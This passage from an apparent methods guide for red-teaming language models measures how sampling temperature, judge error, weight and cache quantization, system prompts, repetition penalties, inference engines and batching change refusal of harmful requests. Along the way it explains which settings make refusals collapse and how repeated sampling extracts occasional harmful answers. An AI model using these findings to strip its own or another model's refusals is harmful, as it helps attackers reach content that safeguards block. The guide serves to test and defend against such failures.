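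Many flips were smaller than a change from refusal to full help. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average, but the figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal and to 17.8% when it was counted as compliance. Flips were also concentrated in certain subjects. In an exploratory analysis that sorted prompts by keyword, 89% of the 112 copyright requests got the same label in fewer than 16 of their 20 responses, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall percentages may therefore not apply to a red team's prompts about weapons or malware.

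The flips at temperature 0 can come from rounding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, but graphics processors can round sums slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Llama 3.1 gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. A team that uses greedy decoding should send at least some prompts several times to check whether its setup gives repeatable results.

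Larsen also calculated how often the label from a small number of responses matches the majority label from all the responses. This analysis covers only Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as judge.

| Responses used | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 10 | | | | | 97.8% |

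On this basis, the October 2026 version of the paper recommends one response under greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when a test mixes temperatures. The number needed at higher temperatures is unclear because Larsen had only five responses at each temperature, and the result from all five matches their majority by definition.

For a red team, though, the majority label is the wrong target because it hides occasional failures. If a model refuses a prompt four times and complies once, the majority label is a refusal, and a test that produces only refusals counts as correct. But the model fails on about 20% of attempts at that prompt, and a test of three responses would miss the failure about half the time. Larsen's sample sizes suit a benchmark that classifies prompts by the model's usual behavior. A red team looking for occasional failures needs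 the much larger sample sizes from the detection formula.

The study's data show why occasional failures matter. Of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs, 454 produced at least one fully compliant response. For half of those 454, the observed rates implied that someone who kept asking would succeed within two attempts on average. This count would miss most failures rarer than about one in 20.

### Higher temperature does not always mean more failures

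Labels can become less stable without responses becoming more harmful. In Larsen's study, the labels changed most at temperature 1.0, but full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help with the request.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models, including recent Qwen and Gemma models, on 2,650 prompts. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they collected ten responses at higher temperatures. At temperature 1.0, between 3% and 17% of these prompts got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal, depending on the model. At 2.0, the range was 15% to 38%. These figures include harmless responses, and some of the prompts were harmless ones that the model had refused unnecessarily.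 The rules for removing unlikely tokens also differed between models. With its default top-p, Llama 3.1 produced almost nothing but gibberish at temperature 2.0, so Howard and colleagues gave it a different rule.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 on 440 unsafe requests in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). Most of their models were versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B that they had trained further on ordinary instructions. The Llama versions complied more often on average at 0.7, but the results for individual versions overlapped so much that a study of only one version could have reached the opposite conclusion. They found no discernible effect for Mistral. They loaded every model at 4 bits, so their results don't establish whether temperature matters more or less at higher precision.

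Broadwater sent 90 prompts repeatedly to four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B barely changed, while GPT-OSS 20B's rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. But Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and most of GPT-OSS 20B's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish. Only 1.3% of its responses at that temperature were harmful. The decline is therefore weak evidence that a higher temperature made the model safer.

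These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies selected their prompts differently. Random sampling can only lower the refusal rate on prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding, and can only raise it on prompts that the model complies with under greedy decoding. Howard and colleagues' main measure includes only prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding, so it could not have shown an increase in refusals. Studies that average over all prompts measure the net effect.

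Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts under greedy decoding and complies with the other 50. At temperature 1.0, it complies in 2% of its responses to the 950 and refuses in 38% of its responses to the 50. On average, this adds 19 harmful responses per 1,000 and removes 19, so the overall failure rate stays at 5%. Comparing only the averages would show no effect of temperature, but an attacker can now get a harmful answer to some of the 950 prompts by asking repeatedly. A team should compare temperatures prompt by prompt as well as on average, and should not assume that greedy decoding is either the safest or the most dangerous setting.

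### When the judge is wrong

So far, the formulas have assumed that the team recognizes every harmful response. Automated judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some harmful responses and flag some harmless ones. If a judge flags a share $s$ of harmful responses and a share $f$ of harmless ones, then, as Nguyen and colleagues set out, the measured failure rate is

$$m = s\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

If the true failure rate is 1%, and a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate will be about 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged responses will be harmless. False alarms make up a larger share of the measured rate as failures become rarer.

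When a team counts a prompt as failing if any of its responses is flagged, false alarms become more likely with each added response. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 39.5% of prompts after 50 harmless responses to each. In their experiment with 100 responses per request, the failure rate varied widely with the choice of judge. A program that checked only for missing refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as failures, a trained classifier counted 80%, and the judge model with written criteria counted 50%. A person who read the responses informally put the figure at about 42%. Some of the responses without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

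A team needs more responses if its judge misses some failures. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful responses, a 1% failure rate looks like 0.8%, so a 95% chance of detecting at least one failure requires 373 responses instead of 299. If the judge finds no failures in $n$ responses, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is $3.75/n$ instead of $3/n$.

The wording of the judge's instructions can change the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to 400 harmful requests, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses with 12 different prompts that shared one definition of harm. For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Results differed by up to 20.1 points among three prompts that had the same structure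 and gave the judge the same role, but were phrased differently. For GPT-4.1, the range across all 12 prompts was only 2.1 points.

Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the experiment shows that the prompts give different results but not which results are correct. Copyright was the main problem, as in Larsen's study. Its harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, while the rate for harassment did not vary. A red team that changed its judge's instructions between two configurations could easily mistake the effect of the new instructions for an effect of the configuration.

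Judge models also disagree with each other, even when they follow the same instructions. Larsen compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Llama 3.1 70B on 35,005 responses. They gave the same label 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the agreement was on refusals. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one judge labeled as full compliance, both judges gave that label to only 1,417 (41%). The share of prompts that flipped fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when the analysis included only responses on which the judges agreed. This drop doesn't show that judge error caused the difference, because borderline responses are both harder to label and more likely to come from prompts on which the model's behavior really does vary.

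A judge can also label identical responses differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for 3.6% of identical pairs from Qwen 2.5 and 0.4% of those from Llama 3.1. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. Nine of the 81 prompts that flipped for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 had five identical responses, so the judge alone must have caused those flips.

Judging each response several times and taking the majority label reduces this kind of noise, but it does not correct for judging instructions that are consistently too strict or too lenient. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction between random variation, which averages out with repetition, and the effect of a scoring method, which shrinks only if the team averages over several methods.

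The most direct check is to have people read some of the responses. Reading everything the judge flagged removes false alarms, which is usually manageable when failures are rare. To look for missed failures, the team also has to read a random sample of the responses the judge passed. If 300 such responses contain nothing harmful, at most about 1% of the passed responses are harmful. That may still be too many when the measured failure rate is below 1%.

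### Reusing responses for other sampling settings

Collecting hundreds of responses under every configuration takes a lot of compute, but some responses can be used to estimate failure rates for more than one configuration. Temperature, top-p and top-k operate on scores the model has already computed. A team that stores those scores can calculate how likely each response would have been under different sampling settings, then use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate under those settings without generating or judging new responses.

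Let $P_a(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the settings that produced it, and $P_b(y)$ its probability under the settings of interest. Each is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, after temperature and any cuts. The response gets the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{P_b(y)}{P_a(y)} = \prod_{i} \frac{p_b(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{p_a(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

The failure rate under the new settings then follows from the definition of $q$:

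$$q_b = \sum_y P_b(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y P_a(y)\,w(y)\,h(y) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(y_j)\,h(y_j)$$

In other words, the team adds up the weights of the harmful responses and divides by the total number of responses.

Suppose the model produced a harmful response of three tokens, "Sure", "," and "here", at temperature 1.0 with both cuts turned off. The candidates for the first token had the same scores as in the earlier example, and the second and third tokens had only two candidates each.

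| Token | Probability at 1.0 | Probability at 0.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 35.6% | 35.8% | 1.00 |
| "," | 60.0% | 64.1% | 1.07 |
| "here" | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.61 |

The product of the ratios is 0.65, so this response counts as 0.65 of a harmful response at temperature 0.7. Adding a top-p of 0.9 removes the two least likely candidates at the first position, which raises "Sure" to 39.4% and the weight to 0.72. With a top-p of 0.7, the other candidate at the third position exceeds the threshold on its own, so "Here" is removed and the weight is 0.

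The method also works for penalties if the software stores the scores before it applies the penalties. In the running example, each of the 16 pairs of system prompt and weight build has 81 configurations above temperature 0, and one set of responses per pair could in principle serve all 81. The 48 greedy configurations take little compute to run directly because each needs only one response per prompt, plus a few repeats to check the setup.

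A token's probability depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary, so storing only the chosen token's score isn't enough. Storing all the scores for a 500-token response would take 128 megabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score. Evaluators need much less storage if they decide on the settings in advance, calculate the response's probability under each one during the run, and save only those probabilities.

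The original run must be able to produce every response that the new settings allow, so it should have truncation, such as top-k, turned off. With a top-k of 20, it could never produce a response that includes the 21st most probable token at any step, and reweighting the other responses cannot make up for its absence. As a partial check, the average weight across all responses, harmful and harmless, should be close to 1. A much lower average suggests that the sample is missing responses that are common under the new settings.

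Long responses cause a more serious problem. Weights are products, so small differences at each token build up until a few responses have enormous weights and the rest count for almost nothing. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. At the first token of the example, moving from temperature 1.0 to 0.7 gives an average squared ratio of 1.0416. If every token contributed as much, 1,000 responses would be worth about 440 after 20 tokens and only 17 after 100. Real responses contain many tokens that are nearly certain at both temperatures and so add little, but a team should calculate the effective sample size before trusting the result. Moving from 1.0 to 0.9 costs much less than moving to 0.7.

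Applying the new settings only to the opening of the response may help, since models often begin to refuse within a few words. In Howard and colleagues' tests, 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen 2.5 gave to one set of harmful prompts began with the same four words. Weights based on the first 20 tokens vary far less than weights based on the whole response. However, they give the failure rate for a mixed procedure, with the new settings at the start and the old ones afterwards, which only approximates the configuration the team wants to test.

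Rare failures also limit the method. If none of the stored responses is harmful, the estimate is zero for every temperature. The $3/n$ upper limit does not carry over to the new settings, because a response too rare to appear at temperature 1.0 could be common at 0.3. A team should confirm any important estimate with a smaller number of new responses.

The team cannot use reweighting if a hosted service returns only text, or if it returns scores for just a few top tokens and the team needs the rest. Even with full access, reweighting cannot replace a run with an untested system prompt or weight build, because these change the scores themselves. The stored scores give $P_a(y)$ but not $P_b(y)$. The team could load the new build and have it score the old responses, which is quicker than generating new ones. But if the new build tends to write different responses, reweighting will give the old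 ones tiny or very uneven weights, and new responses will be more informative.

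## What quantization, system prompts and serving software do to refusal

A team has to generate new responses for each system prompt and each build of the weights it tests, because reweighting existing responses can't replace them. It also has to do this for each choice of serving software, which can change the scores too. The team therefore needs to know which of these options produce different results. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, usually with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because outsiders can't requantize a hosted model or choose the software that serves it.

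### Quality checks miss lost refusals

People who quantize a model often check that it still writes good answers and assume that it still refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 builds of six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. Another 11 were made at 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

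In nine builds, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. The quality measure in the table is BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference text.

| Model | Build | Quality change (points) | Refusal change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
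| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A team that tested safety only if quality dropped would have approved all nine. But how much refusal fell depends on how refusals are counted. By the judge model's count, no 3-bit GGUF build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit Llama build would not have met Kadadekar's ten-point threshold for a serious loss. The largest losses among AWQ and GPTQ builds exceed 50 points by either count.

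Bit width did not predict which builds were safe. GGUF's Q4_K_M format stores weights at about 4 bits, as AWQ and GPTQ did here. As scored by the judge, no Q4_K_M build changed refusal by more than 2.7 points, but AWQ changed it by up to 57 points and GPTQ by up to 51.

A team with dozens of builds may want a quick way to decide which to test first. Kadadekar found that builds that refused less also tended to lose the stock phrases the original model used to open its refusals. A score based on this change flagged all nine builds in the table and one borderline case, and rated about half of the quantized builds as low risk. But Kadadekar calibrated the score on the same builds, so a team would have to recalibrate it for other models. A low score also does not show that a build is safe.

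### Why bit width is a poor level

Quantizing a model to 4 bits could weaken refusal because any change to the weights of that size would, or because of the particular way it rounds each weight. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. It tested three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding throughout and two kinds of start. With a forced start, the model continued from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. With a free start, it wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around refusals.

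Kaya first measured how often labels change without any important change to the model. Two of the models generated 100 replies again from the original weights, and every reply was identical. The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but they worded most forced-start replies differently, and the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of the requests. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. A team that only counted changed labels would have raised a false alarm about the 8-bit builds.

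The default 4-bit builds shifted the behavior of two of the three models, in opposite directions. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. But its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift.

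To find the cause, Kaya measured the rounding error, the difference between the quantized and original weights, and built artificial models with errors of the same size. Some shuffled the error values among neighboring weights, some replaced them with random noise, and one reversed every sign. Other models scaled the real error up or down. The random versions moved the failure rate by up to about seven points, but their average shift was close to zero (+0.4 for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B). Reversing the error reversed the direction of both estimates, and enlarging it increased the shift nearly in proportion.

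A linear approximation describes this pattern:

$$q(W + aE) \approx q(W) + a\,(g \cdot E)$$

Here $q$ is the failure rate averaged over prompts, $a$ is the scale of the error, and $g$ is how much $q$ changes with a small change in each weight. Bit width mainly determines the size of the error $E$. The shift depends on $g \cdot E$, which can be positive, negative or near zero for errors of the same size. For Llama-3.2-3B, the evidence that the exact rounding pattern matters is weaker, because the three shuffled versions also lowered compliance by about five points on average, half the shift in the unshuffled version.

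Kaya's other builds show that bit width does little to determine how quantization changes harmful compliance. A positive number means more harmful compliance than the original model, and shifts smaller than three points are compatible with no change. Blank cells have no reported result.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
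| 4-bit, 32 weights share a step size | 5.00 | +4.1 | |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Mixed 4-bit and 6-bit | 4.77 | +8.0 | |
| 4-bit, 64 weights share a step size | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

The safety ranking of quantization methods also differs between the two models. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, left Qwen2.5-3B unchanged but produced the largest shift in Llama-3.2-3B. An earlier audit of 66 quantized variants, which Kaya cites, found no consistently safest method. A general quality check would not have revealed such shifts. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's predictions of ordinary text barely changed, but it complied 5.8 points less often.

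The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. Kaya labeled a sample of replies by hand and estimated an increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33), while the judge model had found an increase of 6.2. Most replies reached the 128-token limit, and the judge often passed replies that were cut off just as they began to comply. A red team should set the limit high enough for replies to finish.

Each build on a red team's list should therefore be its own level, and the team should compare it with the original on the same prompts. The number of prompts has to be large enough for the labels that change by chance. If a share $c$ of labels changes and the net shift is $d$, the standard error of the shift over $N$ prompts is

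$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{c - d^2}{N}}$$

About 18% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start labels changed at 4 bits. With 562 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 6.2 points. With the 100 prompts of the running example, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and the same shift could easily be due to chance. It is useful to add an 8-bit build to the comparison because it shows how many labels change for no important reason.

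Somebody can also make a build unsafe deliberately, so the team should test the exact file that people will run.

### The model's working memory has a precision too

While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it does not have to recompute them. This store, called the key-value cache, can take up a great deal of memory in long conversations, so serving software may quantize it even when the weights stay at 16 bits.

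Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured what share of the refusals given with a 16-bit KV cache turned into compliance when the cache was quantized to fewer bits. At 4 bits, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% and Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.8%. Llama still kept nearly all of its refusals at 3 bits but lost 58.1% at 2 bits. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Larger models were also affected, with Qwen 2.5 72B losing 98.4% at 2 bits.

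The collapse was sometimes easy to notice. Mistral 7B predicted ordinary text almost as well as before while it lost its refusals, but Qwen 2.5 7B was visibly broken. At 6 bits, its pass rate on an instruction-following test had already fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Some of the Qwen responses that the classifier counted as compliant may have been too garbled to help anyone.

As with weights, the effect of cache quantization depends on more than the number of bits. The simplest method uses one step size $\Delta$ for all the numbers in a layer. A few very large numbers then force a large $\Delta$, and the small ones round to the same few values. If refusal depends on information in the small numbers, rounding erases it. Giving each group of 64 numbers its own step size cut Gemma's loss at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. The same change barely helped Qwen 2.5 7B at 4 bits, but leaving the first two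 layers at 16 bits reduced its loss from 90.3% to 1.9%.

Different 8-bit caches can affect refusal differently. When Xu and colleagues simulated a cache with evenly spaced 8-bit values for Qwen, 0.2% of refusals disappeared. With two 8-bit floating-point formats offered by vLLM, a widely used serving program, 7.1% and 30.3% disappeared. The worse format uses more of its bits for the range of values and fewer for their precision. If people run a model with a quantized cache, that exact cache format is worth testing alongside the 16-bit cache.

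### System prompts change the willingness to refuse

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it distinguishes them better from harmless ones, or because it refuses more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates these two explanations. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight kinds of system prompt, including ones that prioritize refusing, answering, or asking for clarification. They wrote each kind at three levels of detail and in three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. They tested 13 models on two public collections, one of harmful requests and one that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look suspicious.

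Their analysis uses two numbers from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. With $z$ as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily.

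System prompts mostly changed $c$, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that prioritized answering and 0.302 under prompts that prioritized refusing. It was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. More detailed instructions also lowered $c$, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for those that also told the model what to do when unsure. The kind of prompt had a small effect on $d'$, and the level of detail had no significant effect on it.

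For a model with a $d'$ of 2.37, about the average, moving $c$ from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusal of harmful requests from 74% to 81% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A red team that sent only harmful requests would see the improvement but miss the rise in refusals of harmless ones. Red teams should therefore include harmless requests whenever they compare system prompts, as Kaya did when comparing builds.

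These averages are approximate. The judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, was given the response but not the request, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of 105 responses. The analysis also counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, so the 19% to 26% of responses that were non-refusals were not all harmful. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, too few for firm conclusions about any one of them.

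Attack success can vary far more between individual system prompts than between the averages for whole kinds of prompt. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, had a language model write 100 system prompts for Gemma 3 4B and sent 2,622 test requests, nearly all of them attacks, under each. Attack success ranged from 22.1% under the best prompt to 79.6% under the worst. These figures appear to come from a keyword check that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so the true rates of harmful help were probably lower. Even so, a red team that tested with only one of these prompts could have reported almost any rate between those two figures, depending on the prompt it chose.

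Other papers tested system prompts on narrower questions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered a harmful request across a long text in harmless-looking pieces. A system prompt telling the model to consider the danger of the combined information made all three tested models safer, with mixed effects on harmless requests. *OffTopicEval* (2025) measured whether models refuse requests outside the job their system prompt describes, and lengthened that prompt in eight steps. For one Qwen model, refusal of disguised off-topic requests rose from 2.5% to 23.5%, while accuracy on the intended job hardly changed in any model. *PersistBench* (2026) compared general-purpose system prompts in the styles of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found no systematic difference in how often models misused stored memories about the user. It used only 50 samples, so it could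 have missed modest effects, and it measured misuse of memories rather than failure to refuse.

The null result suggests that similar assistant prompts may not need separate levels. Prompts that differ in what they tell the model to prioritize, or in how precisely they do so, are better candidates for separate levels.

### Choosing a few system prompts

A red team can begin with a large pool of candidates and use cheap tests to reduce it. The pool should contain real prompts from products where they are available, and otherwise texts that vary in role, length, priorities and wording. Helm and colleagues describe a calculation that picks representatives from such a pool. The team sends the same $m$ requests under every candidate prompt, and a separate model converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers in which similar texts receive similar values. If $\mu_{iq}$ is the average vector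 for prompt $i$ and request $q$, the distance between two system prompts is

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{q} \lVert \mu_{iq} - \mu_{jq} \rVert^2}$$

The k-medoids method then looks for the set $S$ of $k$ prompts that minimizes

$$\sum_i \min_{j \in S} D_{ij}$$

so that every candidate is close to one of the chosen prompts. Helm and colleagues used this to choose models on which to develop defenses. Three representatives gave 93% to 99% of the benefit of developing defenses on all 23 candidate models, depending on the judge. They did not use it to choose system prompts for a red team, but the calculation would be the same.

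Representative prompts are chosen to be typical, but a red team also wants the prompts under which the model is weakest. The same responses can help find them. For the 100 Gemma prompts, a predictor that combined observed failures with the results of similar prompts scored 0.86 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter after 50 requests per prompt. Guessing would score about 0.25 and perfect ranking 1. But the predictor was trained on results from other system prompts already tested with all 2,622 requests, so it saves work only when a team adds prompts to a pool it has already tested. A team without such a pool can rank its prompts by the failures observed in the 50 requests alone, which was less accurate in the same experiment. This takes 5,000 responses for 100 prompts. As in any search for the worst configuration, the team should then retest the apparent worst prompt with new requests.

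In the running example, a reasonable final list would include no system prompt, the prompt of the product under evaluation, one representative prompt and the worst prompt from the screening. With four weight builds, each additional system prompt adds at least four rows to a two-way array once there are more prompts than levels of any other setting, so ten prompts need at least 40 rows.

### Nobody seems to have measured penalties

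There appear to be no published measurements of how repetition, frequency or presence penalties affect the refusal of harmful requests. What exists is a precise account of when a repetition penalty changes the chosen token. Suppose that the highest-scoring token has a positive score $z_{\text{top}}$ and has already occurred, while the runner-up has not occurred and scores lower by a gap $g$. Under greedy decoding, a penalty $\rho$ makes the runner-up win exactly when

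$$g < z_{\text{top}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) tested this rule on a model that writes code. The rule predicted almost every change across 48,919 positions where its conditions held. In the earlier example, "Sorry" scored 2.4 and "Sure" 2.1, a gap of 0.3. That gap is above the threshold of 0.22 for a penalty of 1.1 but below the threshold of 0.4 for a penalty of 1.2, so only the stronger penalty made the answer open with "Sure".

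The same repetition penalty can be weak in one model and strong in another. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities before the penalty is applied, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But it raises the threshold for a penalty of 1.1 from 0.22 to 0.67, and "Sure" now has the highest score. Results from one model are therefore weak evidence of how another will behave at the same penalty.

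Penalties may matter most in long conversations. If a model has already refused once and the software counts tokens from earlier turns, the penalty lowers the scores of the words the model used to refuse. This is a prediction from the formula, and a team could test it with pairs of conversations that differ only in the penalty. To choose penalty values, a team could draw on *LZ Penalty* (2025), a study of how to prevent repetitive output, which tested frequency penalties from 0 to 1 and repetition penalties from 1 to 1.5, with 1.2 as a standard value. A repetition penalty of 1.1 is also worth testing because some users run it without knowing.

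### Inference engines

An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and generates text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five popular engines and Hugging Face Transformers, using identical 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the attack success rate of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every engine.

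Hidden defaults caused some of the largest differences in the study's accuracy tests. Ollama, an engine popular on personal computers, applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default and added an extra marker at the start of the prompt. Turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score on math problems by 11.7 points. Pape and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for the attacks, so it is unknown how much of the 8.9 points came from defaults that a tester could correct.

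Random label changes could also explain much of the gap between engines. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, so the highest and lowest engines differ by about nine requests. If each of the five engines flipped 10% of the labels in random directions compared with Transformers, the gap would average about seven requests. Kaya's 8-bit builds flipped about that many labels in two models without any net shift. Pape and colleagues repeated the test with 12 random seeds, but greedy decoding gives nearly the same replies each time, so removing this problem would take more requests.

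Smaller changes to the software also alter the text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) kept the same engine and changed only the attention backend, the code for one step of the model's computation, and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Verma warns against treating changed text as a changed result. The same caution applies to refusals, since a model can refuse the same request in different words.

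A team should first set every penalty and sampling option explicitly and check the exact tokens that each engine sends to the model. If people run the model on several engines, the team should then add the engine to the configuration space. An engine setting with three levels triples the running example's 1,344 configurations to 4,032 before constraints, but it adds few tests to a two-way array. The lower bound stays at 16 rows because system prompt and weight build still form the largest set of pairs. Adding a cache setting with up to four formats also leaves that bound unchanged. Constraints will exclude some pairs, since llama.cpp and Ollama load GGUF files and other engines may need a different format.

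If people run the model on only one engine, the team should use that engine and report its version. Pape and colleagues found that among 2,257 conference papers that ran models locally and provided no code, only 36% named the engine.

### Batching

A busy server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can cause rounding differences like those that sometimes change greedy output. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measured whether this affects refusal by sending the same prompts alone and in batches, always with greedy decoding, and comparing the labels for each prompt. The protocol includes ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control, because batching might change all answers equally.

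In the first experiment, with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, labels changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of control prompts. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which lowers the rate for safety prompts to about 0.16%. Most of the others were refusals that the scoring program had misclassified because they were worded differently.

The difference between the rates for safety prompts and controls almost disappeared in a larger test with 15 models. About twice as many responses changed from compliance to refusal as from refusal to compliance. The rate of safety flips ranged from 0% to 2.4% across models. Models whose text changed more often under batching also had more safety flips, so a team can estimate the risk by comparing texts before judging any responses.

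Another experiment tested whether the other requests in a batch affect refusal. It found no overall effect, but it could have detected only a change of 4.7 points or more, and batch sharing could be confirmed from the logs in only 22% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 went from refusal to compliance, an imbalance that is hard to dismiss as chance even though the number of flips is small.

At least one system, vLLM, has an option that prevents these flips by making the arithmetic independent of batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 suspicious cases on vLLM and got 22 flips without the option and none with it.

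The array does not need a column for batch size. A greedy run of 17 configurations with 100 prompts each produces 1,700 labels, and at a flip rate of 0.16%, changing the batch size would alter about three of them, far fewer than Kaya's harmless 8-bit builds changed. A team can fix the batch size at the value used in deployment, or turn on batch-independent arithmetic if the deployed system uses it. It can then send one set of prompts individually and in full batches, and give batching more attention only if many of the responses differ.

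## Whether settings change each other's effect on safety

Most of the experiments on quantization, system prompts and serving software changed one thing at a time. If settings never changed each other's effect on safety, a team could do the same, add up the results and skip the covering array.

The interaction rule concerns trigger interactions, in which a failure occurs only when several settings have particular values together. A single failing configuration can reveal one. In an effect interaction, one setting changes how much another affects the failure rate. For example, raising the temperature might increase the failure rate from 2% to 4% in one build and from 2% to 12% in another. A team has to compare at least four configurations to detect this, in this case both builds at both temperatures.

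### Adding risks or multiplying them

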